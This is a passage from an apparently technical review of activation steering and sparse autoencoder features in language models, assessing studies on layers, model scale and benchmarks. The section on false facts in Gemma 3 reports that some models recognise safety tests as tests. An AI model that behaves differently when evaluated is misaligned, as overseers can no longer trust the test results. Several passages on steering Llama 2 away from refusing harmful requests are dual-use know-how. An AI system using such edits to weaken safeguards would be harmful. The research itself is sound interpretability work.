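Steering had little or no effect at the middle layer and worked at the late ones. For example, a vector for "Paris" made the model place Big Ben in Paris when Billa added it at layer 22, but did nothing at layer 13. Billa concludes that the middle layers encode these answers non-linearly and that non-linear methods might work there. Billa applies this conclusion to all five of the original groups at layer 15, but the paper's layer-by-layer results support it for only three: geography, arithmetic and sequences such as the days of the week. For opposites and analogies, the small network did not reach 50% accuracy until layers 19 and 20.

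The evidence for a non-linear encoding is weak even in those three cases, because Billa compared a small non-linear network trained for the task with the output matrix, which is linear and was not trained for the task. A linear map trained for the task might do as well as the network. Billa also trained an ordinary linear classifier, which recognized the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including layers where steering had no effect. The concept was therefore linearly readable at those layers, but not in the form that the output matrix uses. Billa also tried the tuned lens, which learns a linear correction for each layer from general text. It made answers accessible two to five layers earlier, but a gap to the small network remained. Since the correction was not specific to the task, the remaining gap doesn't prove non-linearity either.

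Steering can also work for some broader behaviors when accessibility is low. Billa steered refusal successfully at the middle layer of a small Llama model, and Tan and colleagues got positive average effects at layer 13 of 32. The accessibility measure fits cases where steering should produce one particular next token.

### Five rival explanations

Braun lists several possible reasons for unreliable steering. Together with the possibility of a badly estimated vector, they make different predictions:

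| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Badly estimated direction | A different fixed vector works on the same prompts |
| Wrong strength | Effects are too weak or overshoot, but small steps go the right way |
| Overlap with other concepts | The outcome depends on what else the text contains |
| Curvature | The best direction depends on where the activation lies on the curve |
| Context-dependent geometry | A vector works in the kind of context it came from and fails in others |

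**Strength** explains weak effects better than it explains reversals. Tuning the strength contributed to the large improvement in function vectors. But a prompt whose score falls as α rises over the whole range from −1.5 to 1.5 needs a different direction rather than a different α. Braun rejects strength as the main cause because the lengths of the activation differences vary about equally in steerable and unsteerable datasets. This argument is less convincing, because the distance between the activations for two answers need not match the steering strength needed to change the model's choice between them.

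**Bad estimation** can come from too few examples or the wrong ones. Braun's results mostly rule out too few examples. The experiments used 250 pairs, and for most datasets a vector from only 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500. The wrong examples remain a possible cause, although Braun argues that better training data cannot solve the problem because seven types of prompt all gave similar results. All seven types used the same questions with different text around them, so a flaw in the questions would affect them all. The test prompts also kept one fixed format, and Braun notes that this may have favored vectors built from prompts in that format.

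Braun also found that a linear classifier could separate the two groups of activations even in the least steerable datasets, along a direction other than the steering vector. This is weak evidence that a better vector exists, because Braun fitted the classifier to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and measured the separation on those same activations. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

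Overlap alone cannot explain why the same vector v helps on one prompt and has the opposite effect on another. If later layers measured the target concept with a dot product, adding v would change the result by the same amount on every prompt, whatever other concepts were present. The effect can change sign only if later layers respond to v differently depending on the prompt.

Gao and colleagues propose the cylindrical representation hypothesis to explain how overlap could produce such differences. For a given prompt, the cylinder's axis is the line from the current activation to one that would express the target concept in fluent text. A steering vector built from many prompts has one part along this axis and a perpendicular part that mixes the target with other concepts. The perpendicular part helps if the target outweighs the other concepts, and otherwise it delays or suppresses the target.

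According to the theory, we cannot predict which of these will happen, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same vector. In the earlier example, one unit each of a, b and c adds up to zero, which is also the activation of a text that contains none of them.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each prompt, they recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared in the output. Prompts with similar difference vectors did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.034 at the Gemma layer they highlight). The theory predicts this result, but curvature could also produce it, and so could noise, since a language model judged when the concept appeared.

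In another test, they removed the perpendicular part of the steering vector. The concept then appeared only at higher values of α, and the text stayed coherent for longer. This also fits the theory, but removing part of a vector shortens it, which weakens the steering at any given α and would produce both effects by itself. Replacing the perpendicular part with a random one of the same length would have been a better control.

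The near-zero correlation and Braun's result do not necessarily conflict, because Gao and colleagues compare individual prompts while Braun compares datasets. Similarly, in Braun's data, vectors from different prompt types mostly succeeded on the same datasets, with correlations often above 0.8, but not on the same individual questions, where some correlations were negative. It is therefore much easier to predict which behaviors steering can change than which prompts it will work on.

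**Curvature** would make the activation differences point in different directions, as they do in the datasets that are hard to steer. Braun takes this disagreement as a sign that a fixed vector is too simple for these behaviors. But disagreement can also arise without curvature. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial activations, which used a linear encoding, lower agreement went with poorer recovery of the direction (rank correlation 0.90). Because the simulation assumed linearity, it can't rule out curvature in real models.

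Bhattarai and Alhanai also estimated how many dimensions the activation differences occupy in real models. This number correlated only weakly with steering success, at 0.16 to 0.39. The weak correlation is little evidence about curvature, because a curve has only one dimension however strongly it bends, and noise around a straight direction can add many more.

**Context-dependent geometry** has some support, but the effect looks moderate. Tan and colleagues took vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts that told the model to show or avoid the trait being steered. Steering was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Datasets that were easy to steer with ordinary prompts mostly stayed easy, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behavior more. This is a problem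 in practice because people often want to steer a model toward something it would not normally do.

### Could better data and tuning fix it?

A defender of linear steering can argue that these studies mostly test one way of applying it. The strongest support is that tuning raised the share of combinations in which function vectors nearly matched five examples from 20% to 52%, even though each edit still added a fixed vector. In Billa's experiments, the edit had no effect in the middle of the network but a large effect at a late layer. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, used one layer per model for all their datasets, after finding that the best layer varied little, and Braun and colleagues used the same layer for Llama.

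The data may also be at fault. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may be too small or too poor in quality, and steering with a poor dataset would fail on both of their models. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's simulation, noise alone was enough to spoil the vector. Averaging can also miss the best fixed vector, since ReFT-r1's trained vectors beat difference-in-means in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

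This reply explains many failures, but probably not all. Almost half of the function vector combinations still fell short after generous tuning, and at least 29% of prompts moved the wrong way under each of seven ways of prompting for the same traits. A more direct test would be to train the best possible fixed vector for each of Braun's 36 datasets and apply it to new questions. If about a third of the prompts still moved the wrong way, neither averaging nor the choice of strength could be the main problem. Flawed questions could still be a cause, so the test would also need datasets checked by hand.

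## Does linear steering get harder as models grow?

Some studies have found that steering has less effect on larger models, some that it has more, and others no clear trend. Most of these studies did not adjust the steering strength to the size of the activations, which can differ more than fortyfold between models, so their results are hard to compare.

"Scale" can also mean the number of concepts a model represents. Larger models presumably represent more concepts, which could crowd the concepts' directions together, but they also have more dimensions. Mathematical bounds on how many concepts fit in a given number of dimensions are less discouraging for steering than one might expect.

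### Steering strength is not comparable between models

How much a steering vector disturbs an activation depends on how long the activation is. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports an average length of 9.4 at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 403.3 at a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. A steering vector of length 4 would be 43% as long as a typical activation in Llama and 1% as long in Gemma, although the two models have almost the same number of parameters. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the ratio alongside α:

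relative strength = (length of αv) / (average length of h at that layer)

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, found that steering a Llama model with α = 2 and a Qwen model with α = 60 gave the same relative strength, about 0.14, and had qualitatively the same effects.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that the largest activation entries grow with model size within the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. An edit of fixed size could then have less effect in a larger model just because it is smaller relative to h. But difference-in-means vectors may grow too, so one has to measure their size relative to h in each model.

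### Llama 2 and Llama 3

The most direct evidence of a decline comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters toward or away from refusing harmful requests, using multiple-choice questions. They tried every layer and recorded the largest effect in each model. Their results fit the curve

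peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so almost the whole decline happens between the two smaller models. It also has three adjustable numbers and only three models to fit, which makes it a poor basis for predictions about other sizes.

Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in a larger model "drowns out" the steering vector. But they did not try a range of strengths or scale the vector to the size of the activations, so the steering may simply have been weaker in the larger models.

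Another study that Ali co-wrote makes this more plausible. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B and 70B at many strengths (α) and averaged the results over behaviors such as honesty, power seeking and several personality traits. Both models reached the same peak effect, but steering worked in the intended direction for α between 0 and 2 in the 8B model and between 0 and 6 in the 70B model. The 70B curve looked like the 8B curve stretched horizontally, so comparing the two models at α = 1 would make the larger one look harder to steer.

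If activations in the 70B model are about three times as long relative to its steering vectors, the two curves would line up on a relative scale. Hao and colleagues did not measure this ratio and list measuring it as future work.

They also concluded that larger models withstand steering better, because the coherence of the 8B model's answers fell much faster as α increased. This difference could again come from the units of α, and the conclusion conflicts with their own results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At α = 2, vectors built from 89 examples raised the 8B model's score by 3.7% and lowered the 70B model's by 8.4%. With vectors built from a single example, the 8B model's score fell by 30.7% and the 70B model's by 60.0%. If the 70B model only needed a larger α for the same effect, it should have lost less than the 8B model at equal α. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls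 of Steering Vectors* (2026) also found larger side effects on safety in larger Qwen models.

How much steering can change a model's behavior also depends on how the model behaves without it. Hao and colleagues point out that a model that is honest 95% of the time can become at most 5 percentage points more honest. A larger model that already behaves as intended has less room to improve, even if the vector works just as well. This may partly explain why steering toward refusal had less effect than steering away from it in all three Llama 2 models, which had been through safety training.

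### Pythia and Qwen

Billa reports that the number of steerable concepts rises from 5 of 23 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to 9 of 23 in the 6.9B model. But "steerable" here means that the concept's linear accessibility exceeds 0.1 at some layer, which is a prediction that steering will work. The measured effect of steering, the average rise in the probability of the target answer, is much less regular:

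| Pythia model | Concepts with accessibility above 0.1 | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

The effect was as large in the 410M model as in a model 17 times its size, so Billa's claim that it grows about 3.4-fold with scale depends entirely on the weak result for the smallest model.

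The number of accessible concepts may also rise because larger models answer more prompts correctly. Accessibility was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, and at most 0.17 on prompts it got wrong.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show most clearly how much the measurement method matters. For each of 24 concepts, including cities, people and animals, they computed a difference-in-means direction from sentences about the concept and neutral sentences. They then added each direction while the model completed neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is". For Paris, for example, they measured how much the edit favored words related to Paris over those related to Tokyo.

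The first, deliberately simple experiment used the same layer depth and the same α in every model and measured only the probability of the first token. The effect grew steadily from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, so steerability appeared to emerge with scale. But the steering vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activations' length, with no clear relation to model size.

Wu, Zhao and Chen could not compare the models reliably just by scaling the vector to the activations. With a relative strength of 1 at two-thirds of the model's depth, steering could reliably control 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts in the five models from smallest to largest, an apparent decline. When they instead chose the best layer and strength on some concepts and tested them on the others, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. Steering worked best at about 80% of every model's depth, so the layer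 they had picked by hand was too early for all five.

With this last method, the average effect grew by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The trend is not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that no trend exists. Ruling out an increase of about 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models. The five Qwen3 models also come from separate training runs, so they may differ in more than size.

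The apparent growth showed up only when raw units were combined with a hand-picked setting and a measure that looked only at the first token. When Wu, Zhao and Chen instead compared target words with control words, they found no significant trend, even with a fixed layer and raw strengths.

Steering also had a clear effect in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In some families, the effect was weaker than in the next smaller model tested. It fell from 11.0 in Llama-3.1-8B to 4.5 in the 70B model, and from 13.1 in Qwen3-14B to 4.9 in the 32B model. In Gemma 2, it was about the same at 27B as at 9B. Wu, Zhao and Chen tried only 6 combinations of layer and strength for the large models, compared with 15 for the smaller Qwen3 models, so they may have missed the best setting. But the 6 combinations included the depth that worked best in the smaller Qwen3 models, so the effect may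 really decline above 14B.

### False facts in Gemma 3

The most pessimistic evidence comes from a 2026 blog post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*. Some models recognize safety tests as tests, and one proposed remedy is to steer them toward treating the tests as real. As a stand-in for this, the post's author tried to make Gemma 3 models give a false answer to "What type of bird is a caracara?", where the correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At increasing steering strengths, the author counted the answers that contained "owl" and used five simple Python problems to measure the damage to the model's other abilities.

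The smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they called the caracara an owl and could still write code. This range narrowed as the models grew, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author found a similar pattern with a question about a capital city and one about a planet, but tested these only on the three smallest models.

The post does not report steering strengths relative to activation size, so the widths of the usable ranges may not be comparable across models. However, the failure of the largest models does not depend on units, because a model that becomes incoherent before steering takes effect has no usable strength on any scale.

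The experiment is small, with three questions and one pair of words for each vector. One commenter objected that it used only the simplest kind of steering, and that moving activations in a straight line might take them away from the more complex shapes they form in larger models. The author accepted that better methods might work, but said developers would then have to keep finding new ones as models improved. Another commenter reported testing a different method that acts through the model's weights on Gemma 3 models from 270M to 12B, without finding a clear limit.

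False facts may also be an unusually hard target. The author thought this explained most of the overall difficulty, but was more worried that the difficulty increased with model size. The author mainly suspected that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so an edit in one place is not enough. Larger models may also have higher confidence in the right answer, which could be tested by choosing facts for which confidence is equal across model sizes.

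This may reconcile the post with the Qwen3 results. "My favourite … is" has no correct answer for a steering vector to override. As models grow, introducing a topic could stay easy while steering a model away from a correct answer it would otherwise give gets harder.

| Study | Models | Target | Result as size increases | Strength scaled to activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | refusal | smaller peak effect | no |
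| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | average of several behaviors | same peak effect, at higher strengths | no |
| Billa | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | one-token answers | more accessible concepts, irregular steering effect | no |
| Wu, Zhao and Chen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | topics such as cities and animals | no significant trend | yes |
| *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* | Gemma 3 | false facts | usable range narrows and disappears | not stated |

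### Recovery from steering

A model can also recover from steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them toward an unrelated topic. They steered by adding the decoder direction of one SAE feature at every token. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although the steering was still active.

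When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses. The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Differences in activation size can't easily explain the gap between models, because McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each feature, at the point where first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average.

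Model size is still only one possible explanation. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate its effect from those of architecture and training, and only one of their models has 70 billion parameters. They also steered that model at 41% of its depth, compared with 48–62% in the others, which left more layers to correct the disturbance.

Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so it does not need to detect the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections succeeded. Steering made a successful restart less likely. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about half of its corrections succeeded.

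The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues had the steered model continue from different texts and scored the relevance of each continuation. The score was 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction of the same length. The correction may just remind the model of the question more effectively, or the model may counteract the vector.

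Explicit recovery is currently too rare to make steering fail in most cases, but prompting can make it more common. An instruction to stop and return to the topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues counted only restarts that the model put into words, so a larger model could also recover in ways they did not measure.

Linear steering still works in at least one frontier model. Billa cites a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, which found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect its behavior. This rules out a general failure of linear steering at that scale, but one model can't show a trend with size, and emotions are a different target from false facts.

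### How many concepts fit into a layer?

The other possible problem with scale is crowding. Garg and colleagues consider a layer with d dimensions and m concepts, of which at most k are present in any text. The activation is a sum of the concepts' written directions, each multiplied by an amount between −1 and 1. They ask how large d must be for every amount to be recoverable from the activation to within a small error ε, whichever concepts are present.

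| Way of recovering the amounts | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Non-linear decoder | about k log(m/k) are enough |
| One linear probe per concept | about k² log m are enough, and about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

These formulas leave out constant factors, and the second row also leaves out the dependence on ε, so they describe how the required number of dimensions grows but don't give exact counts.

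One can work out how many dimensions are enough for linear probes by giving each of m concepts a random direction. With d roughly (log m)/μ² dimensions, one can choose these directions so that any two have a dot product below μ. Suppose a text contains k concepts, and each concept's probe is the same as the direction in which it is written. Each of the other concepts in the text then adds less than μ to the probe's reading, so the total error is less than kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε and makes d roughly (k² log m)/ε².

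Garg and colleagues prove that nearly this many dimensions are necessary by considering the table of dot products between all probes and all written directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each probe has to detect its own concept. In a space with few dimensions, the other entries cannot all be tiny, so any sufficiently large group of concepts contains an interfering pair. This makes interfering pairs so numerous that at least one probe responds to 2k other concepts. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so a text containing those k concepts makes the probe wrong by more than ε.

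The number of dimensions that are enough for linear probes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts, so going from a million concepts to a trillion doubles it. Doubling the number of concepts present at once quadruples that number of dimensions. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe does not substantially change the requirement, even though a ReLU could filter out the interference in the example of three concepts in a plane.

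The two requirements differ greatly in a rough calculation. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. If we treat features as concepts, with m = 34 million and k = 300, and set all constants to 1, k log(m/k) is about 3,500 and k² log m is about 1.6 million. For comparison, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions.

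The linear bound covers the worst possible combination of concepts, in which all the interference adds up, so it does not show that language models must use non-linear decoding. In most texts, positive and negative interference would partly cancel. If the signs are random, the total typically grows with √k instead of k, and the required number of dimensions grows roughly with k instead of k².

The bounds concern reading concepts out of an activation and don't imply that steering fails when there are many concepts. If accurate linear probes exist, so does a fairly selective steering vector. When a text contains one unit of a single concept, its activation is that concept's written direction, a. The concept's own probe must output about 1 on a, and every other probe must output a value within ε of 0. Because the probes are linear, adding αa to any activation changes the target probe's output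 by about α and every other probe's output by at most αε. For ε = 0.1 and α = 3, no other output changes by more than 0.3.

Linear steering may still work in a space that holds too many concepts for linear probes. As in the example of three concepts in a plane, a non-linear decoder could detect an increase in the target concept and no change in the others, as long as the number of concepts stays within the decoder's limit.

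These guarantees get weaker in practice. Engineers often use steering strengths (α) well beyond a concept's natural range, and the possible side effects grow in proportion to α. A difference-in-means vector may also differ from the concept's written direction. Later layers can also link concepts that were separate at the edited layer.

Larger models are therefore not necessarily more crowded. If k stays fixed, doubling d roughly squares the number of concepts a layer can store at the same worst-case error. Crowding would get worse if k grew faster than about √d, but none of the comparisons of steering across model sizes measured how many concepts were present at once.

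## How well do sparse autoencoder features steer?

On AxBench, prompting far outscored difference-in-means steering, and single sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored even lower than difference-in-means, averaging 0.165 out of 2. Later studies report SAE scores two to four times as high, mostly because they chose and labelled features differently. But these studies also tested different concepts, and one computed the score differently, so only part of the gain is comparable with the original result.

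### From a trained feature to a steered text

SAE training does not reward features for changing what the model writes. What each feature represents has to be worked out after training. Usually a program collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and a language model writes a short label describing what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, offers labels for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. To steer, an engineer searches the labels for a concept, picks a feature, and either clamps it or adds a multiple of its decoder direction.

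Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature made steering with SAEs famous in 2024. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and clamping it showed that a feature learned without labels can dominate a model's output. But it was one striking feature out of millions, and when clamping it made the model describe itself as the bridge, the model also stopped answering questions properly.

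### The AxBench comparison

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues tested steering at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, using the instruction-tuned version of both models. For each of these four layers, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels, so every concept came with an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods needed examples instead, so for each concept GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model served as examples without it.

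The steered model then responded to ten instructions from a public collection, with up to 128 tokens each. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best one for each concept on five of the instructions, and reported the results on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated every text 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The score of a text is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

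score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, give real examples. When they steered with a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The harmonic mean is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. When they steered with a feature for China, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction. Any zero makes the total zero, so this response scored 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.

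A text scores either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one SAE-steered text in six scored above zero on all three ratings.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (learned edit of activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a few added weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
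| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE, labelled feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, best detector | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

Difference-in-means beat SAE features fairly narrowly, doing better on 59% of concepts (counting ties as half) and on only 52% at layer 31 of the larger model. SAE features also beat some vectors built from labelled data, such as the direction of a linear probe, which scored 0.098.

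The gap between the SAE and ReFT-r1 is more informative. Both methods add one fixed vector, so the SAE's score of 0.165 is far below what such an edit can achieve. Clamping the SAE features widened the gap, lowering the SAE's average to 0.088. Either the SAE contains no direction as good as the one ReFT-r1 learned, or the benchmark used the wrong features.

### What the labels got wrong

In a benchmark built from SAE feature labels, a wrong label lowers only the SAE's score, even though the design seems to favor SAEs. Suppose a feature that responds to baseball bats is labeled "flying animals". GPT-4o-mini writes texts about flying animals, and difference-in-means learns a vector for flying animals from them. The SAE feature still pushes the model toward baseball, so the judge gives it a zero.

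Wu and colleagues acknowledge that label quality is partly responsible, and a second test in AxBench suggests that the labels were often poor. The test measures how well each method detects a concept, scored as the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so chance is 0.5. The labelled features averaged 0.695, and difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.942. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to find the feature in each SAE that best detected the concept, the SAE average rose to 0.917. The SAE therefore often contained a feature that detected the concept much better than the one labelled with it.

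But steering with these better detectors did not help at all, as the last row of the table shows. It should have helped if labels were the only problem, so a feature that detects a concept well can apparently still be bad at producing it.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, make this distinction precise with two scores. They apply the logit lens, which Billa used on activations, to a feature's decoder direction and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits. A feature has a high input score if the tokens that activate it are on this list, and a high output score if amplifying it makes the model likely to write a token on the list.

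To compute the output score, they run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with and without strongly amplifying the feature. Each time, they find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If it has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is almost exactly 1 for any token with a non-negligible probability. The second term is usually close to zero after a neutral opening. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the model's next token is the one the feature promotes most.

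One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, which is active on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at moderate strength has no recognizable effect. At high strength, the model repeats "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength makes the model continue "She saw" by describing a girl whose hair is a mess. At a higher strength, the model only repeats "hair".

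In both Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and those in the last third high output scores. Few features score high on both. A label based on what activates a feature is therefore least reliable for steering in the late layers, where features affect the output most directly.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, estimate how common the mismatch is. They had an AI agent describe separately what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. The descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. The difference can be mild, as in their example of a feature that responds to cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". An AxBench judge looking for cats would still give a text with those words but no cats a zero for the concept.

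There is also a mathematical reason why activations alone can't determine which feature to use. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that two models can agree on every recorded text and still respond differently to an edit. Recorded texts show how the output changes only along directions in which their activations vary, so they contain no information about the effect of an edit that moves the activation in some other direction.

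To fix this, they propose computing the gradient, which measures how the output changes in response to a tiny edit and takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. They tested it by switching off single features in four combinations of model and SAE. When this changed the probability of the answer, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance probably in part because it uses only the last token, and so predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there. The experiment measured only the probability of a given answer, not the quality of longer steered texts.

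### How much does choosing by output help?

Arad and colleagues tested their output score on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B. They dropped all features with an output score below a threshold and averaged the steering scores of the rest. With the strictest threshold, 0.1, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They call this a two- to threefold improvement and describe SAEs as competitive with supervised methods.

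That description compares the filtered scores with AxBench's published 0.191 and 0.140. In Arad and colleagues' own experiment, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at one layer and by 1.2 at the other. The rest of the difference arose because their unfiltered scores were already higher than AxBench's. They suggest that this came from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judge, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o-mini.

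Their scoring formula is a likelier cause. They averaged each rating over a concept's five test texts and then took the harmonic mean of the averages. Suppose four texts follow the instruction fluently without mentioning the concept, and the fifth is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction. All five would get zero if scored individually. But the averages are 0.4 for the concept, 1.6 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and their harmonic mean is 0.83. Averaging first never lowers the overall score, and it raises it most when a method produces the concept and follows the instruction in different texts. The scores for the supervised methods come straight from AxBench, so they were not raised in this way.

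The filter also removes concepts from the test rather than finding better features for them, so it does not help anyone who wants to steer toward a discarded concept. In a random sample of features from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The remaining concepts might also be easier for difference-in-means or ReFT-r1, but Arad and colleagues did not check this.

The gain within one experiment does hold up elsewhere. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained their own SAEs and compared two ways of choosing features. Besides the output score, they tried a measure of how much amplifying a feature changes the probability of the model's most likely next token, whatever that token is:

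| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score improved results by 71–80%. The newer measure's lead is less certain. Wang and colleagues sorted features into groups by this measure, steered with several groups and kept the best one for each SAE, so the result will look good partly by chance. Both methods again raise the average by leaving out some features and their concepts.

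### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) replaced the feature labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums covering subjects from cooking to physics. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active and treated a high share as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They matched features to tags by how well these predictions agreed with the posts' actual tags. After removing rare tags, and features with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best pairs.

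They then clamped these features in Gemma-2-9B and scored the results with AxBench's method. At the two layers they tested, labels from several forums raised feature steering to roughly the level of AxBench's LoRA scores, about 0.6, but prompting still scored higher.

Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength in AxBench separately for every method and concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features. The strength tuning therefore does not make this comparison unfair. The newer study selected the strength on about 15 instructions at a time and tested it on the remaining 5, while AxBench used 5 for selection and 5 for testing. The additional data makes a poor choice less likely and may have raised the newer study's scores somewhat.

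The choice of feature-tag pairs is a bigger problem. AxBench required a vector for every concept on its list, however awkward, while Jørgensen and Hansen started from all features and all tags and kept the pairs that matched best. Their topics, such as China, dinosaurs and posters, are also simpler than Neuronpedia labels such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". Prompting also scored clearly higher on the new labels, which suggests that they are easier for any method. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun it. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well toward common topics, but not that SAEs match LoRA on the same task.

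As a control, they also steered with 100 random features under their original Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as badly as in AxBench. Clamping, the larger number of instructions and the judge therefore can't account for most of the improvement. In another comparison, they kept the Neuronpedia labels for both selected and random features. The selected features still steered better, even without the output-score filter, so selection helps without the new labels too.

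The output score mattered surprisingly little here, given that detection alone had failed in AxBench. A plausible reason is that the two searches ran in opposite directions. AxBench started with a concept and looked for its best detector, even if no feature in the SAE fitted it well. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches, and a feature that is active throughout posts about one topic may be more likely to also represent that topic in the output.

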